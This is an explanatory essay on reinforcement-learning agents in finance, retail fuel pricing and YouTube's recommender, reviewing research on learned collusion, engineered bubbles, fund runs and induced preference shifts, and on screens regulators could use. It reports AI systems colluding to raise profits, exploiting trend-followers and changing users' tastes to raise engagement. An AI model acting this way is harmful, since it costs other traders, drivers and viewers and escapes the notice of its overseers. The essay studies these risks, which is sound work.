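The speculators got there in stages. While both were picking mostly at random, large orders were profitable because the rival was often trading little. So as exploration faded, both traded heavily, their profits shrank, and the entries for large orders fell. Eventually, in situations where the last price had moved only moderately, a small order had the higher entry. This started a feedback loop, in which small orders moved the price moderately and so brought back the same situation, where small orders earned more and more. After a large price move, aggressive trading still had the highest entry, which is how the punishment arose without anyone programming it.

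It is less clear whether the punishment deters anyone. In the example above, one period of renewed competition costs a speculator $125, less than the $141 gained by deviating, so a punishment would have to last longer or be harsher than ordinary competition to deter deviation. Dou and colleagues report that in their tests no small deviation was worth making. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) examined a similar pattern among simulated shops and concluded that retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising shop would choose, and that high prices survived because the programs never tried the profitable cuts. If that is also true of the traders, large deviations might be profitable even though small ones are not. Removing the last price shows that the speculators needed it to learn restraint, but does not show that the threat of punishment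 kept them restrained.

### Timid trading when prices are noisy

With a lot of noise trading, the price reveals little about what the other speculator did, so a price trigger cannot work. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a single period, it gained and its rival lost. The rival did not react, yet the extra profits remained.

Dou and colleagues attribute them to over-pruning, in which the speculators discard aggressive strategies too early. Suppose a speculator places a large buy order and the noise trader happens to buy too. The price jumps, the speculator overpays, and its estimate of the value of large orders drops so far that it stops placing them. If the noise trader happens to sell instead, the speculator makes an unusually large profit, places large orders again, and learns from the next few that they are less profitable than the first one suggested. The speculator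 therefore corrects its overestimates of large orders but not its underestimates. Large orders disappear because they are more exposed to noise than small ones. Both speculators end up trading less aggressively, and both earn more as a result.

The researchers call the price-trigger pattern "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning "artificial stupidity". When speculators cared more about future profits, collusion grew stronger at low noise, as one would expect if punishment sustains it, but changed little at high noise. More noise weakened the price-trigger pattern and strengthened over-pruning, so the extra profit was smallest at intermediate noise levels. Adding speculators, up to nine, reduced the extra profit from both. A rule limiting what trading programs can remember might stop price triggers, but the researchers warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

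Other traders lose either way. In the $103 example, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way to the true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. The paper measures price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders relative to the variance of the noise trader's orders, so making the speculators' orders a quarter smaller reduces it by 44%. In the simulations, more collusive outcomes had less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity. A firm would not see these harms in its own reward, which goes up.

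Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", counting 322 variants of it in 44 pages and asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level in a situation where either speculator could gain for a period by deviating at the other's expense. They concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion under the definition in earlier work on pricing. Brown has a point about ordinary usage, especially when two programs simply trade too cautiously in the same way, but changing the word would not change the outcome for the people on the other side of the trades.

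### Bubbles built for trend-followers

The speculators in the collusion experiment react to the last price but do not plan. Goldstein describes the follow-up as giving them some structure to anticipate how events will unfold, a method called "coupled Q-learning". The follow-up also uses a different market, which *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes as containing positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

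When good news raised the asset's true value, the speculators bought heavily together and pushed the price well above it. The trend-followers bought as the price rose. The speculators then sold their holdings together, and the price fell back to the true value. The reverse can happen after bad news. Speculators using ordinary Q-learning, a less capable algorithm, did not produce this harmful pattern.

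The scheme needs trend-followers, and its profit depends on the loop gain, g. Suppose the speculators' buying raises the price by $1, and trend-followers respond to every price change by trading enough to move the price by a further fraction g of that change in the same direction. The total rise is then 1/(1−g) dollars, or $2 at g = 0.5. The speculators bought at an average of $0.50 above the starting price, and they sell as the price falls from $2 to $1 above it, at an average of $1.50. They make $1 a share at the expense of the trend-followers, whose selling then pushes the price the rest of the way down. At g = 0.2 the profit is only $0.25 a share, and at g = 0 there is none. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the arbitrageurs, but it is consistent with Dou's result that the speculators settle on such strategies when feedback trading is strong.

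The scheme is harder to sustain than simple restraint. If two speculators each hold half of the shares in the example, the one who sells first gets an average of $1.75 above the starting price and leaves the other with at most $1.25, so each has a reason to sell first. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator spoils the bubble at the start, the other has little left to punish with. According to Dou, the speculators overcame both problems with a more complex version of the price trigger.

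The result also depends on there being traders to exploit. If real trend-followers repeatedly lost money this way, some would run out of funds and others would change their methods, so g would fall.

### A run on a healthy fund

Anand and colleagues study a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must each decide whether to redeem a share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it pays out, so each redemption leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

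2θ·(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. Below θ = 0.5 everybody should redeem. Above about 0.77 everybody should stay, even if all the others leave. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 do, and the two choices are equal when exactly 20 redeem.

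In the first simulation, the fund's investors were all Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1, trained for 500,000 rounds. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. This is the best choice if every other investor is equally likely to redeem or stay, and it is a fairly sensible way to deal with the uncertain middle range of θ.

The researchers then made the payoff risky without changing its average. The fund now earned a return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain return of 2θ. The Q-learners redeemed over almost the whole range of θ, including values far above 0.77, although the change should not matter to an investor who cares only about the average. Staying was fully stable only at θ = 1, where the fund cannot default. In the ECB bulletin, Anand and colleagues contrast this "lose-lose" outcome with the "win-win" that colluding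 algorithms achieve for themselves.

Investors run by a language model behaved differently. The researchers sent the same description of the fund to DeepSeek's R1 model 30 separate times, once for each investor. The risk of default had almost no effect, because the model calculated expected values. When fundamentals were strong, all 30 investors stayed. In the middle range, some stayed and some redeemed. At θ = 0.6, their written reasoning contained the correct break-even figure of 20 redemptions, but they made different assumptions about one another. Some expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everybody, some expected them to play safe, and some treated both as equally likely.

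Investors reasoned more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. At θ = 0.55, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates were below some cut-off. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed, but this time the split came from differences in their estimates rather than conflicting beliefs. R1 is a 2025 model, and later models reason much better. Better reasoning might not help in the middle range, though, because even a perfect reasoner would find no basis in the description for preferring one assumption to another.

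### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learners' flight to the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March coined the term in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.08 on average. Each round is separate, so the last term of the Q-learning formula drops out, and the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. If an investor with an accurate estimate of 1.08 stays and the fund defaults, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972, which is below 1, so the investor then redeems.

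Two good rounds would correct this by raising the estimate to 0.995 and then to 1.015. But the investor has left the fund and can experience those rounds only if a random pick brings it back. With the exploration schedule that Anand and colleagues used, random picks make up less than 1% of decisions by the end of training, and half of those are "redeem". The investor would need about 600 rounds on average to collect two rounds of staying. An investor who does return will not stay long, either. Two defaults in a row drive out any investor, because they lower even an estimate at its ceiling of 1.2 to 0.972.

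A lower learning rate helps a great deal. At 0.01, one default lowers the estimate only to 1.069, and it takes eight in a row to push it below 1. However, the investor would also be slower to notice a fund that had really got worse.

The margin is often much wider in the fund experiment than in this example, but it narrows when investors exit. In the table, θ = 0.9 and the investor's estimate is accurate.

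| Others who redeem | Average payoff from staying | Defaults in a row before the investor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 6 |
| 15 | 1.61 | 5 |
| 29 | 1.18 | 2 |

Every Q-learner that stays in the fund suffers the same default, so their estimates of the value of staying fall together. The first to leave make staying less profitable for the rest, so it takes less bad luck to make them leave too. A single Q-learner might well stay in a fund that a group of 30 would abandon.

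Over-pruning in the collusion experiment is nearly the same bias. In both cases the learner gives up the risky action too soon, which raises the speculators' profits but hurts the fund investors. Yang (2025), a discussant of the collusion paper, reports simulations in which the bias helps stability. Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often than theory predicts, because attacking is the risky choice there. Whether Q-learners stabilise or destabilise a market therefore depends on which action is the safe one.

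The bulletin suggests circuit breakers to limit sudden outflows. In the numerical example, a pause in redemptions would also correct the estimate after a default, provided that the system kept learning during the pause. An investor who could not leave would experience the good rounds that followed, and two such rounds would be enough to correct it.

### Would deployed traders behave like this?

Goldstein argues that results from simulated AI traders are quite credible for real markets. Researchers worry that human subjects will behave differently outside the laboratory, but AI agents, he says, "do not know the difference". The same program would follow the same rule in both places, but what a Q-learner does depends on its rewards, its rivals and the length of its training, all of which may be different in a real market. Dou and colleagues make a more modest claim for their collusion paper,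 calling it a "proof of concept" and saying that the next step is a model with realistic, estimated markets and deep learning.

One difference is the learner. A table with 46,500 entries is tiny, and firms that use RL would more likely use neural networks, which can take in far more information. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread even in pricing, the field where most of these simulations began. The evidence so far suggests that the problem persists with better learners, though it comes from tests in related markets rather than reruns of the original one. Dou and colleagues found that letting the speculators observe more of the past strengthened price-trigger collusion. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) reports that neural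 networks earned profits above the competitive level in trade execution, the task for which banks are known to have used RL. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders in a simulated power market kept profits high, particularly when the network was congested, but describes the result as an alarm bell and not as conclusive.

Training time is a more serious problem. The collusion runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If an option expired every minute of the US trading day, 20 million periods would take about 200 years. Yang asks whether anybody trains for that long, and whether market conditions would stay the same long enough to provide the data. The collusion paper's answer is that firms train in simulators before they trade, much as developers train self-driving cars on virtual roads.

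But that answer creates a new problem, because two firms with separate simulators would not be training against each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this, again with simulated shops. When they froze programs from separate training runs and paired them up, coordination fell by 80%. The review of pricing algorithms mentions a similar earlier study, in which collusion broke down when policies left the environment they had trained in. A price trigger is a kind of private convention, and there is no reason for programs trained separately to share one. They could still develop one if they kept learning after deployment, but then the long training would have to happen in the real market.

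Over-pruning probably transfers better to new partners, because noise makes a speculator timid regardless of which partner it trained with. Two firms that trained separately in noisy simulators could each deploy a timid trader, and each would profit from the other's timidity from the first day. Nobody seems to have tested this by pairing frozen traders from separate runs, although it would be easy.

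The traders in these experiments are also identical except for randomness in their training. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested different types of agent together. Two language-model agents setting prices took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion, but when one of them faced a Q-learner instead, none of the ten runs reached it within 1,000 rounds. However, real traders may share errors if they are trained on similar data or run the same underlying model, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A market in which most firms rented the same few models would resemble these experiments more than today's market does.

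Finally, the markets are very simple. The speculators know the asset's true value exactly, there are only two of them in the main results, and no new competitor arrives to take advantage of their restraint. The amount of noise matters most. By the paper's formulas, a speculator's typical order in the main setting is somewhat over 100 units. The noise trader's orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise runs, and price triggers stop being the main mechanism once that figure passes roughly 3. Collusion therefore works mainly through price triggers only when random trading is no more than a few per cent of informed trading. Informed traders normally prefer markets with many other orders to hide among, so real markets are probably closer to the noisy case, where the mechanism is over-pruning.

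In the fund experiment, by contrast, investors experience thousands of defaults, which is why they become so cautious. A real system trained on ten calm years might never have seen one. In the example with payoffs of 1.2 and 0, it would estimate the payoff from staying at 1.2 instead of 1.08. A first default would lower that estimate only to 1.08, so the system would still stay. Such a system would be too confident rather than too cautious, and would look healthy until several defaults came close together.

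## Fuel pricing algorithms in Germany

Retail petrol is one of the few real markets where researchers have looked for evidence that pricing programs learn not to undercut each other. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Adoption raised margins (roughly, the pump price minus the wholesale price), but only at stations with competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

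Neighbouring stations form a feedback loop when each sets its price partly in response to the other's. A station with no competitor has no such loop. If only one of two neighbours uses the software, a person still sets the other's prices, but if both use it, the whole loop is automatic. The study's comparison of these cases therefore tests the loop as well as the software.

### How simulated sellers punished a price cut

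In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had already simulated what such a loop might produce. They had two Q-learners set prices for competing products that each cost 1 to supply. Competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge a little over 1.9. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two programs' most recent prices, so its Q-table had 3,375 entries.

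Profits settled 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning and exploration rates. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In runs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54, even when the forced cut was only to 1.74. Once free to choose again, the first program also charged a low price. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profits, and over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

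Programs without memory kept prices close to the competitive level. With memory, adding sellers lowered profits, but not to the competitive level. In the main setting, profits settled 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Finding the stations that had adopted the software

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report price changes in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Bundeskartellamt (the Federal Cartel Office). Apps and websites then show the prices to drivers. The data do not show how a station chose a price, so the researchers had to infer which stations used the software.

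Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a summary of the accepted article, which they co-wrote. The researchers expected the software to change four things: how many times a day a station changes its price, how fast it responds to rivals, how strongly it reacts to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it reacts to the local weather. For each station and each measure, they looked for the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software seems to have become widely available.

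Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. Brands have subsidised new technology before, such as electronic payment, so a brand's decision could make its stations more likely to adopt, but it should have little to do with the manager of any one station. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also tried local broadband quality as the instrument, since most of this software runs in the cloud, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

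However, a brand could change its pricing policy when it introduces the software, and the brand instrument would then capture both changes. The comparison between markets partly addresses this problem, because a general decision to raise margins should also raise them at stations without competitors.

### Which margins rose, and when

In the 2021 draft, stations that were alone in their postcode area saw no significant change in their average margin after adopting the software, and their highest prices fell. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped these stations too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

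Clark and Ershov's summary, which is closer to the published article, puts the increase at about 15% for adopters in general. In markets with two or three stations, the increase was almost 40% where all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. The 9% and 28% figures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* come from a 2020 working paper listed under Assad. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for the smaller markets. The difference between kinds of market appears throughout, so it deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

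According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues see this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning. But most adopters started using them in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the data cover only about six months of higher margins in a typical market where every station adopted.

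The delay is also hard to reconcile with Q-learning as Calvano and colleagues simulated it. Their programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or some 230 years at ten price changes a day. Training in advance would shorten this. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Even that recovery could take a petrol station several years. Commercial software presumably learns faster than a Q-table, and it trains on past data before it sets any prices. The delay could also mean that owners took a year to trust the software and stop overruling it, although its developers claim that most customers let it run by itself.

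Where two neighbouring stations had both adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after the other did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The draft concludes that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

### Was it learned collusion?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Assad and colleagues are more careful and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or fuel brand.

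Nobody observed the software, so some of the stations classed as adopters may just have had a new manager or a new head-office policy. Random mistakes like these would normally make an effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the difference between markets. The evidence on faster responses is weaker, because response speed was one of the measures used to identify adopters. But that cannot explain why stations responded faster to price cuts but not to price rises.

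It is also unclear whether the software used RL. Clark and Ershov say developers reveal little about their algorithms, but that many "will use reinforcement learning techniques" and feed sales results back into later decisions. The harm was real and there is good evidence for the feedback loop, but the evidence for RL and live learning comes largely from marketing material. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted software from a single outside developer, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same product, its designers could have built it to limit price competition, or it could have passed information between the stations, without either station's program learning to collude. Clark and Ershov propose a census of pricing software to find out.

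Faster reactions to rivals' prices could also raise prices on their own. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, and one cuts its price by 1 cent. Its sales rise to 1,300 litres, so it earns €91 an hour instead of €80. Once the other station matches the cut, sales return to 1,000 litres each and the first station earns €70 an hour. If the lower prices last for the rest of a 12-hour day, whether the first station gains from its cut depends on how quickly the other matches it.

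| Rival matches after | Gain or loss from the cut over 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | +€48 |
| 5.7 hours | about zero |
| 10 minutes | −€117 |

A fixed rule to match every price cut within ten minutes would make this cut unprofitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews the field evidence and cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, which found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The German draft found no such rise when only one of two stations adopted, so faster pricing at one station was evidently not enough to raise prices there, though faster pricing at both might have been.

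High prices can also persist without punishment. If two programs ignore each other and happen to cut prices at the same time, neither gains many customers. Each may then estimate that demand barely responds to price, and raise its own. Calvano and colleagues describe this as a known risk in systems that leave competitors out of their demand estimates, and distinguish it from collusion. This mechanism would explain why both stations had to adopt the software for prices to rise, but programs that ignored each other would not have matched each other's cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can sustain prices above the competitive level without punishment, through what it calls naive collusion. The simulated shops of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, described earlier, also suggest that punishment is not necessary.

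The remedy differs in each case, even though the customer pays the same. A regulator could ban a matching rule or break up a shared data source. A rule against two programs that separately learned not to undercut each other would be much harder to write.

### The noon rule of 2026

On 1 April 2026, after the Iran war had driven up fuel prices, Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon. They can still cut prices at any time. The rule applies whether or not a station uses pricing software, but it directly changes the feedback loop.

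*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, according to ZDFheute's *Studie zu Spritpreisen*, with the largest increases at small chains and independent stations. The effect on diesel was unclear. Two weeks is a short period, and no German stations were exempt from the rule to serve as a comparison. Still, n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported in September that prices had not fallen as hoped and that the upper house of parliament was considering the rule's future.

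One possible reason is that undercutting is riskier when a station can no longer reverse a price cut until the next noon. Stations can also all raise prices at the same time, at noon, so none has to go first. Something similar happened in Australia without algorithms. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that retailers in Perth, which had a daily limit on price changes, moved to a new pricing pattern far more smoothly than those in Melbourne, where a dispute over timing lasted almost five years. In Melbourne, staff made the pricing decisions.

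### Screens that could run continuously

Public price data made the German study possible. Clark and Ershov note that these data also let an algorithm train on its rivals' past prices and monitor their current ones perfectly. The authorities could use the same data to repeat much of the study every week.

A first screen would look for structural breaks in stations' price data, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) show can reveal a change in pricing technology. The test needs some data from after a break, but if margins really took a year to respond, it could have identified markets to watch well before drivers paid more.

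The second would track margins, which the transparency unit already estimates, as Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) shows. During a fuel tax cut in May and June 2026, stations' diesel margins were nearly 3.3 cents a litre higher than in the first quarter. The 2021 draft attributes about the same increase, 3.2 cents, to software in two-station markets, so an alarm based on average margins could not distinguish the two increases. A better measure would be the difference in margins between stations with competitors and stations without any in the same region, because taxes and wholesale prices affect both. Even a clear alarm would only show where to investigate. Andreas Mundt, head of the Bundeskartellamt, said in March that an unusually wide gap between crude oil and pump prices would not by itself suggest illegal conduct, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Iran-Krieg*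 (2026).

Price-matching speed is the time between a rival's price change and the station's own, and is easy to calculate. Price cuts and rises need separate figures because only the response to cuts changed in the German study. Fast matching is not suspicious in itself, because it can also come from a policy such as the price-matching guarantee that Shell introduced in Germany in May 2015, as Cabral, Dürr and colleagues describe, two years before the software spread. The screen should therefore look for a sudden change in matching speed at a station or in a market.

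To look for punishment, an analyst would follow each price cut for several days and record whether the rival matches the new price or undercuts it, and how long both take to return to the earlier price. If the rival undercuts a small cut and prices then climb back, that would resemble the pattern in the simulation. Clark and Ershov's evidence from Germany is closer to simple matching. This screen would miss naive collusion, a limitation noted in *Learning to Charge More*, so the analyst would also need the margin comparison.

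Where the screens agree, an authority could examine the software itself. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. An investigator could feed in a rival's price cut and see how the program responds.

The noon rule has made some of these screens harder to use. According to the Bundeskartellamt, stations now change prices just under eight times a day on average, compared with up to 50 times in some cases before, so there are fewer responses to measure. Stations can return prices to their old level only at noon, which hides how quickly a program would otherwise have raised them. Because every station had to change its pricing on 1 April 2026, a break in the data on that date cannot be used to identify which stations installed new software.

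## YouTube's reinforcement learning recommender

Google's engineers have published how YouTube's recommender uses RL. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned from users' reactions and then helped choose what those users saw next. The evidence that this loop harmed anyone is much weaker, and comes mostly from outsiders, who could not see which part of YouTube's software had produced a recommendation.

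### State, action and reward

The state is a list of numbers that summarises what a user has watched, and a neural network updates it as the user watches more. An action is the choice of one video from a catalogue of millions. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity, though Google has not published the formula, and a video that the user doesn't click gets a reward of zero. Each video also gets credit for rewards over the next 4–10 hours, so a video that starts a long viewing session gets more credit than one that the user watches just before leaving.

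A Q-table would be too large here, so the engineers used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The policy gives every video a probability, and training raises the probability of videos that led to high rewards.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's recommender the cleanest public case of RL inside a mature production system, but notes that the RL policy was only one of several programs that each nominated a short list of videos. A separate model then ranked the combined list.

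During the published tests the model trained continuously on events less than 24 hours old. That is live learning in batches, much like Cursor's.

### Learning from an older policy's choices

The policy was trained on logs of videos chosen by its earlier versions and by YouTube's other recommenders. Suppose the logs contain 90 football videos and 10 cooking videos, and users like both equally. Football then has nine times as many successes in the training data, so without a correction the new policy also shows football 90% of the time, and the next version is trained on logs with the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect. Even if cooking videos earned twice the reward, uncorrected training would produce a policy that shows them only 18% of the time.

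The correction gives each logged example a weight of π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy would choose that video and β is the probability that the older mix of policies would. If the new policy is currently split evenly between the topics, each football example has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each cooking example has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights for each topic then add up to 50. YouTube's logs did not record β, so a second output of the neural network estimated it.

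These weights can be very large. If the old policies chose a video once in 1,000 times and the new one would choose it half the time, the video gets a weight of 500, so one lucky viewing would count as 500. The engineers therefore capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

Chen and colleagues made another simplification that matters for steering. They left out the ratios for every later recommendation in the sequence, because including them makes the estimates too erratic. An exact correction would multiply in those ratios, since the new policy would have made different choices there too.

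The "top-K" in the title refers to a further adjustment for showing a whole page of videos. If the policy fills a page with K random draws, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training for that outcome multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, 0.6 at 20%, and almost zero at 50%. Training therefore stops promoting a video once it is very likely to be on the page, which leaves room for others.

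### The live tests

The published results are now history, but they remain the most detailed that YouTube has released on this policy.

| Change tested | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for older policies' choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Extending the correction to a whole page | +0.85% | −0.16% |

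The gains cannot be added together, because each test started from a system that already included the previous change. They also don't measure the value of RL, because both systems in each comparison used it.

The correction weakened one feedback loop, nearly tripling the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old policy's favourites. It is less clear whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, but they also treated the next change as an improvement even though the number of videos viewed fell. Both figures are proxies for user benefit, and the tests did not examine whether anyone's tastes had changed.

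The tests of the two corrections were also limited because only a small share of users received the new policy, so nearly all of its training data still came from users on the old one. Such tests can show how a new policy performs when trained on its predecessor's data, but not what happens once it is trained mostly on data from its own recommendations.

The test of randomised recommendations partly addressed this. The engineers split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, and gave the last group the randomised policy. They trained each of the two models on data from the large group plus one of the small ones, so only about a twentieth of the training data still differed between the models.

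### What platforms disclosed in 2025 and 2026

YouTube now uses RL in more places. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL model related to Q-learning ranks the videos on the watch page. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes RL policies that rank the homepage and decide whether to send a user a notification.

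Zhang and colleagues gave the notification policy better predictions of how users would react, such as whether someone who dismissed a notification would visit anyway. In their test, YouTube sent 7.2% fewer notifications, 1.05% fewer users opted out of them, and the number of daily users rose by 0.17%. So a policy that learns from engagement does not always send more notifications, and YouTube does track at least one sign of annoyance. But this test again compared two versions of an RL system.

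Language models now help design the recommender's reward. Wang and colleagues describe agents built on Google's Gemini that analyze user logs, rewrite parts of the ranking model, train the revised model and choose which versions to test on live users. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final figures. One agent-written reward added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content, and it raised the main site-wide metric by 0.05%. The agents run roughly 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run one to ten.

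This resembles the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, described earlier, in which selecting among several learners produced strategies that no single learner had pursued. The ranking model's reward covers one session, but the agents compare versions over days or weeks and keep those that perform best. They could therefore favour a reward that succeeds by changing users, without anyone noticing why it succeeds. The agents' published instructions limit how far one unnamed metric may rise. The paper does not describe any check for changes in users' tastes.

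Other companies have disclosed less. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, said in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that a recommender trained partly with RL handled about a quarter of requests in its main apps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) cites Facebook's own papers from 2018 and 2020, which are too old to show what the company does now.

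### Five showings that change a taste

A small example shows how much an RL recommender can gain by changing what people like. Suppose an app will show a user five videos, each on topic A or topic B. The user clicks on an A video with probability 0.5 every time. The probability for a B video starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time the user sees one.

| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected clicks |
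|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

A policy that maximises the next click shows A, because the user would click on A with probability 0.5 and on B with probability 0.4. These probabilities stay the same as long as it shows A, so it always shows A, for an expected total of 2.5 clicks. A policy that maximises total clicks shows B, which gets slightly fewer expected clicks on the first showing but raises the expected total to 3.0. By the end, the user would click on B with probability 0.9.

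A policy doesn't have to look far ahead to favor topic B. Topic A is better over two showings, the topics tie over three, and B is better over four or more. If the policy discounts future clicks, B is still better over five showings as long as each click counts for at least 57% as much as the one before.

The change can still happen when the policy looks only at the next click. If the app happens to show B twice while exploring, the click probability rises to 0.6, and the policy will show B from then on.

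Krueger and colleagues found a stranger failure in a second test, in which an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next step. A Q-learner that gives no weight to future rewards should not make this trade, but in three of five runs it did so 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it made most of its trades just as the reward from the previous one arrived, and it attributed that reward to the new trade.

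This incentive could act on the system that Chen and colleagues built, because its horizon of 4–10 hours is long enough for a user to see five videos on one topic. But the system's simplified correction weakens the incentive. It values a first showing of B by what happened next in the logs, when older policies were choosing the videos. If those policies went back to A, the sequence earned 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.4 clicks, less than the 2.5 from showing A throughout, so B appears worse. The policy would probably learn the benefit of B only if the logs already contained runs of B.

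*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method but applies the ratios over several steps. This should better estimate what the new policy would achieve with its own later choices. It should also make it easier for the recommender to find changes in users' tastes that increase its reward, so anyone making this kind of improvement has a reason to start measuring taste at the same time.

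### Preference shift in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose measuring such changes before deployment. One of their measures scores the videos a policy chooses against users' initial tastes. In the example above, five showings of B would score 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, against 2.5 for A. If a designer adds this score to the expected clicks with equal weight, both policies get 5.0. Giving the initial tastes more weight would favor A, and giving them less would favor B.

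A second measure uses the tastes that users would have developed under random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts. This accounts for people's interests changing anyway.

They tested both measures on simulated users whose tastes could drift in ways that made their choices more predictable and so raised engagement. The table gives the total score for each policy.

| Policy | Engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by natural shifts |
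|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL, long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term RL got the most engagement and shifted users' preferences the most, concentrating them in one area. The next-step policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding both measures to the objective largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary RL, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies would accept that loss based on a simulation.

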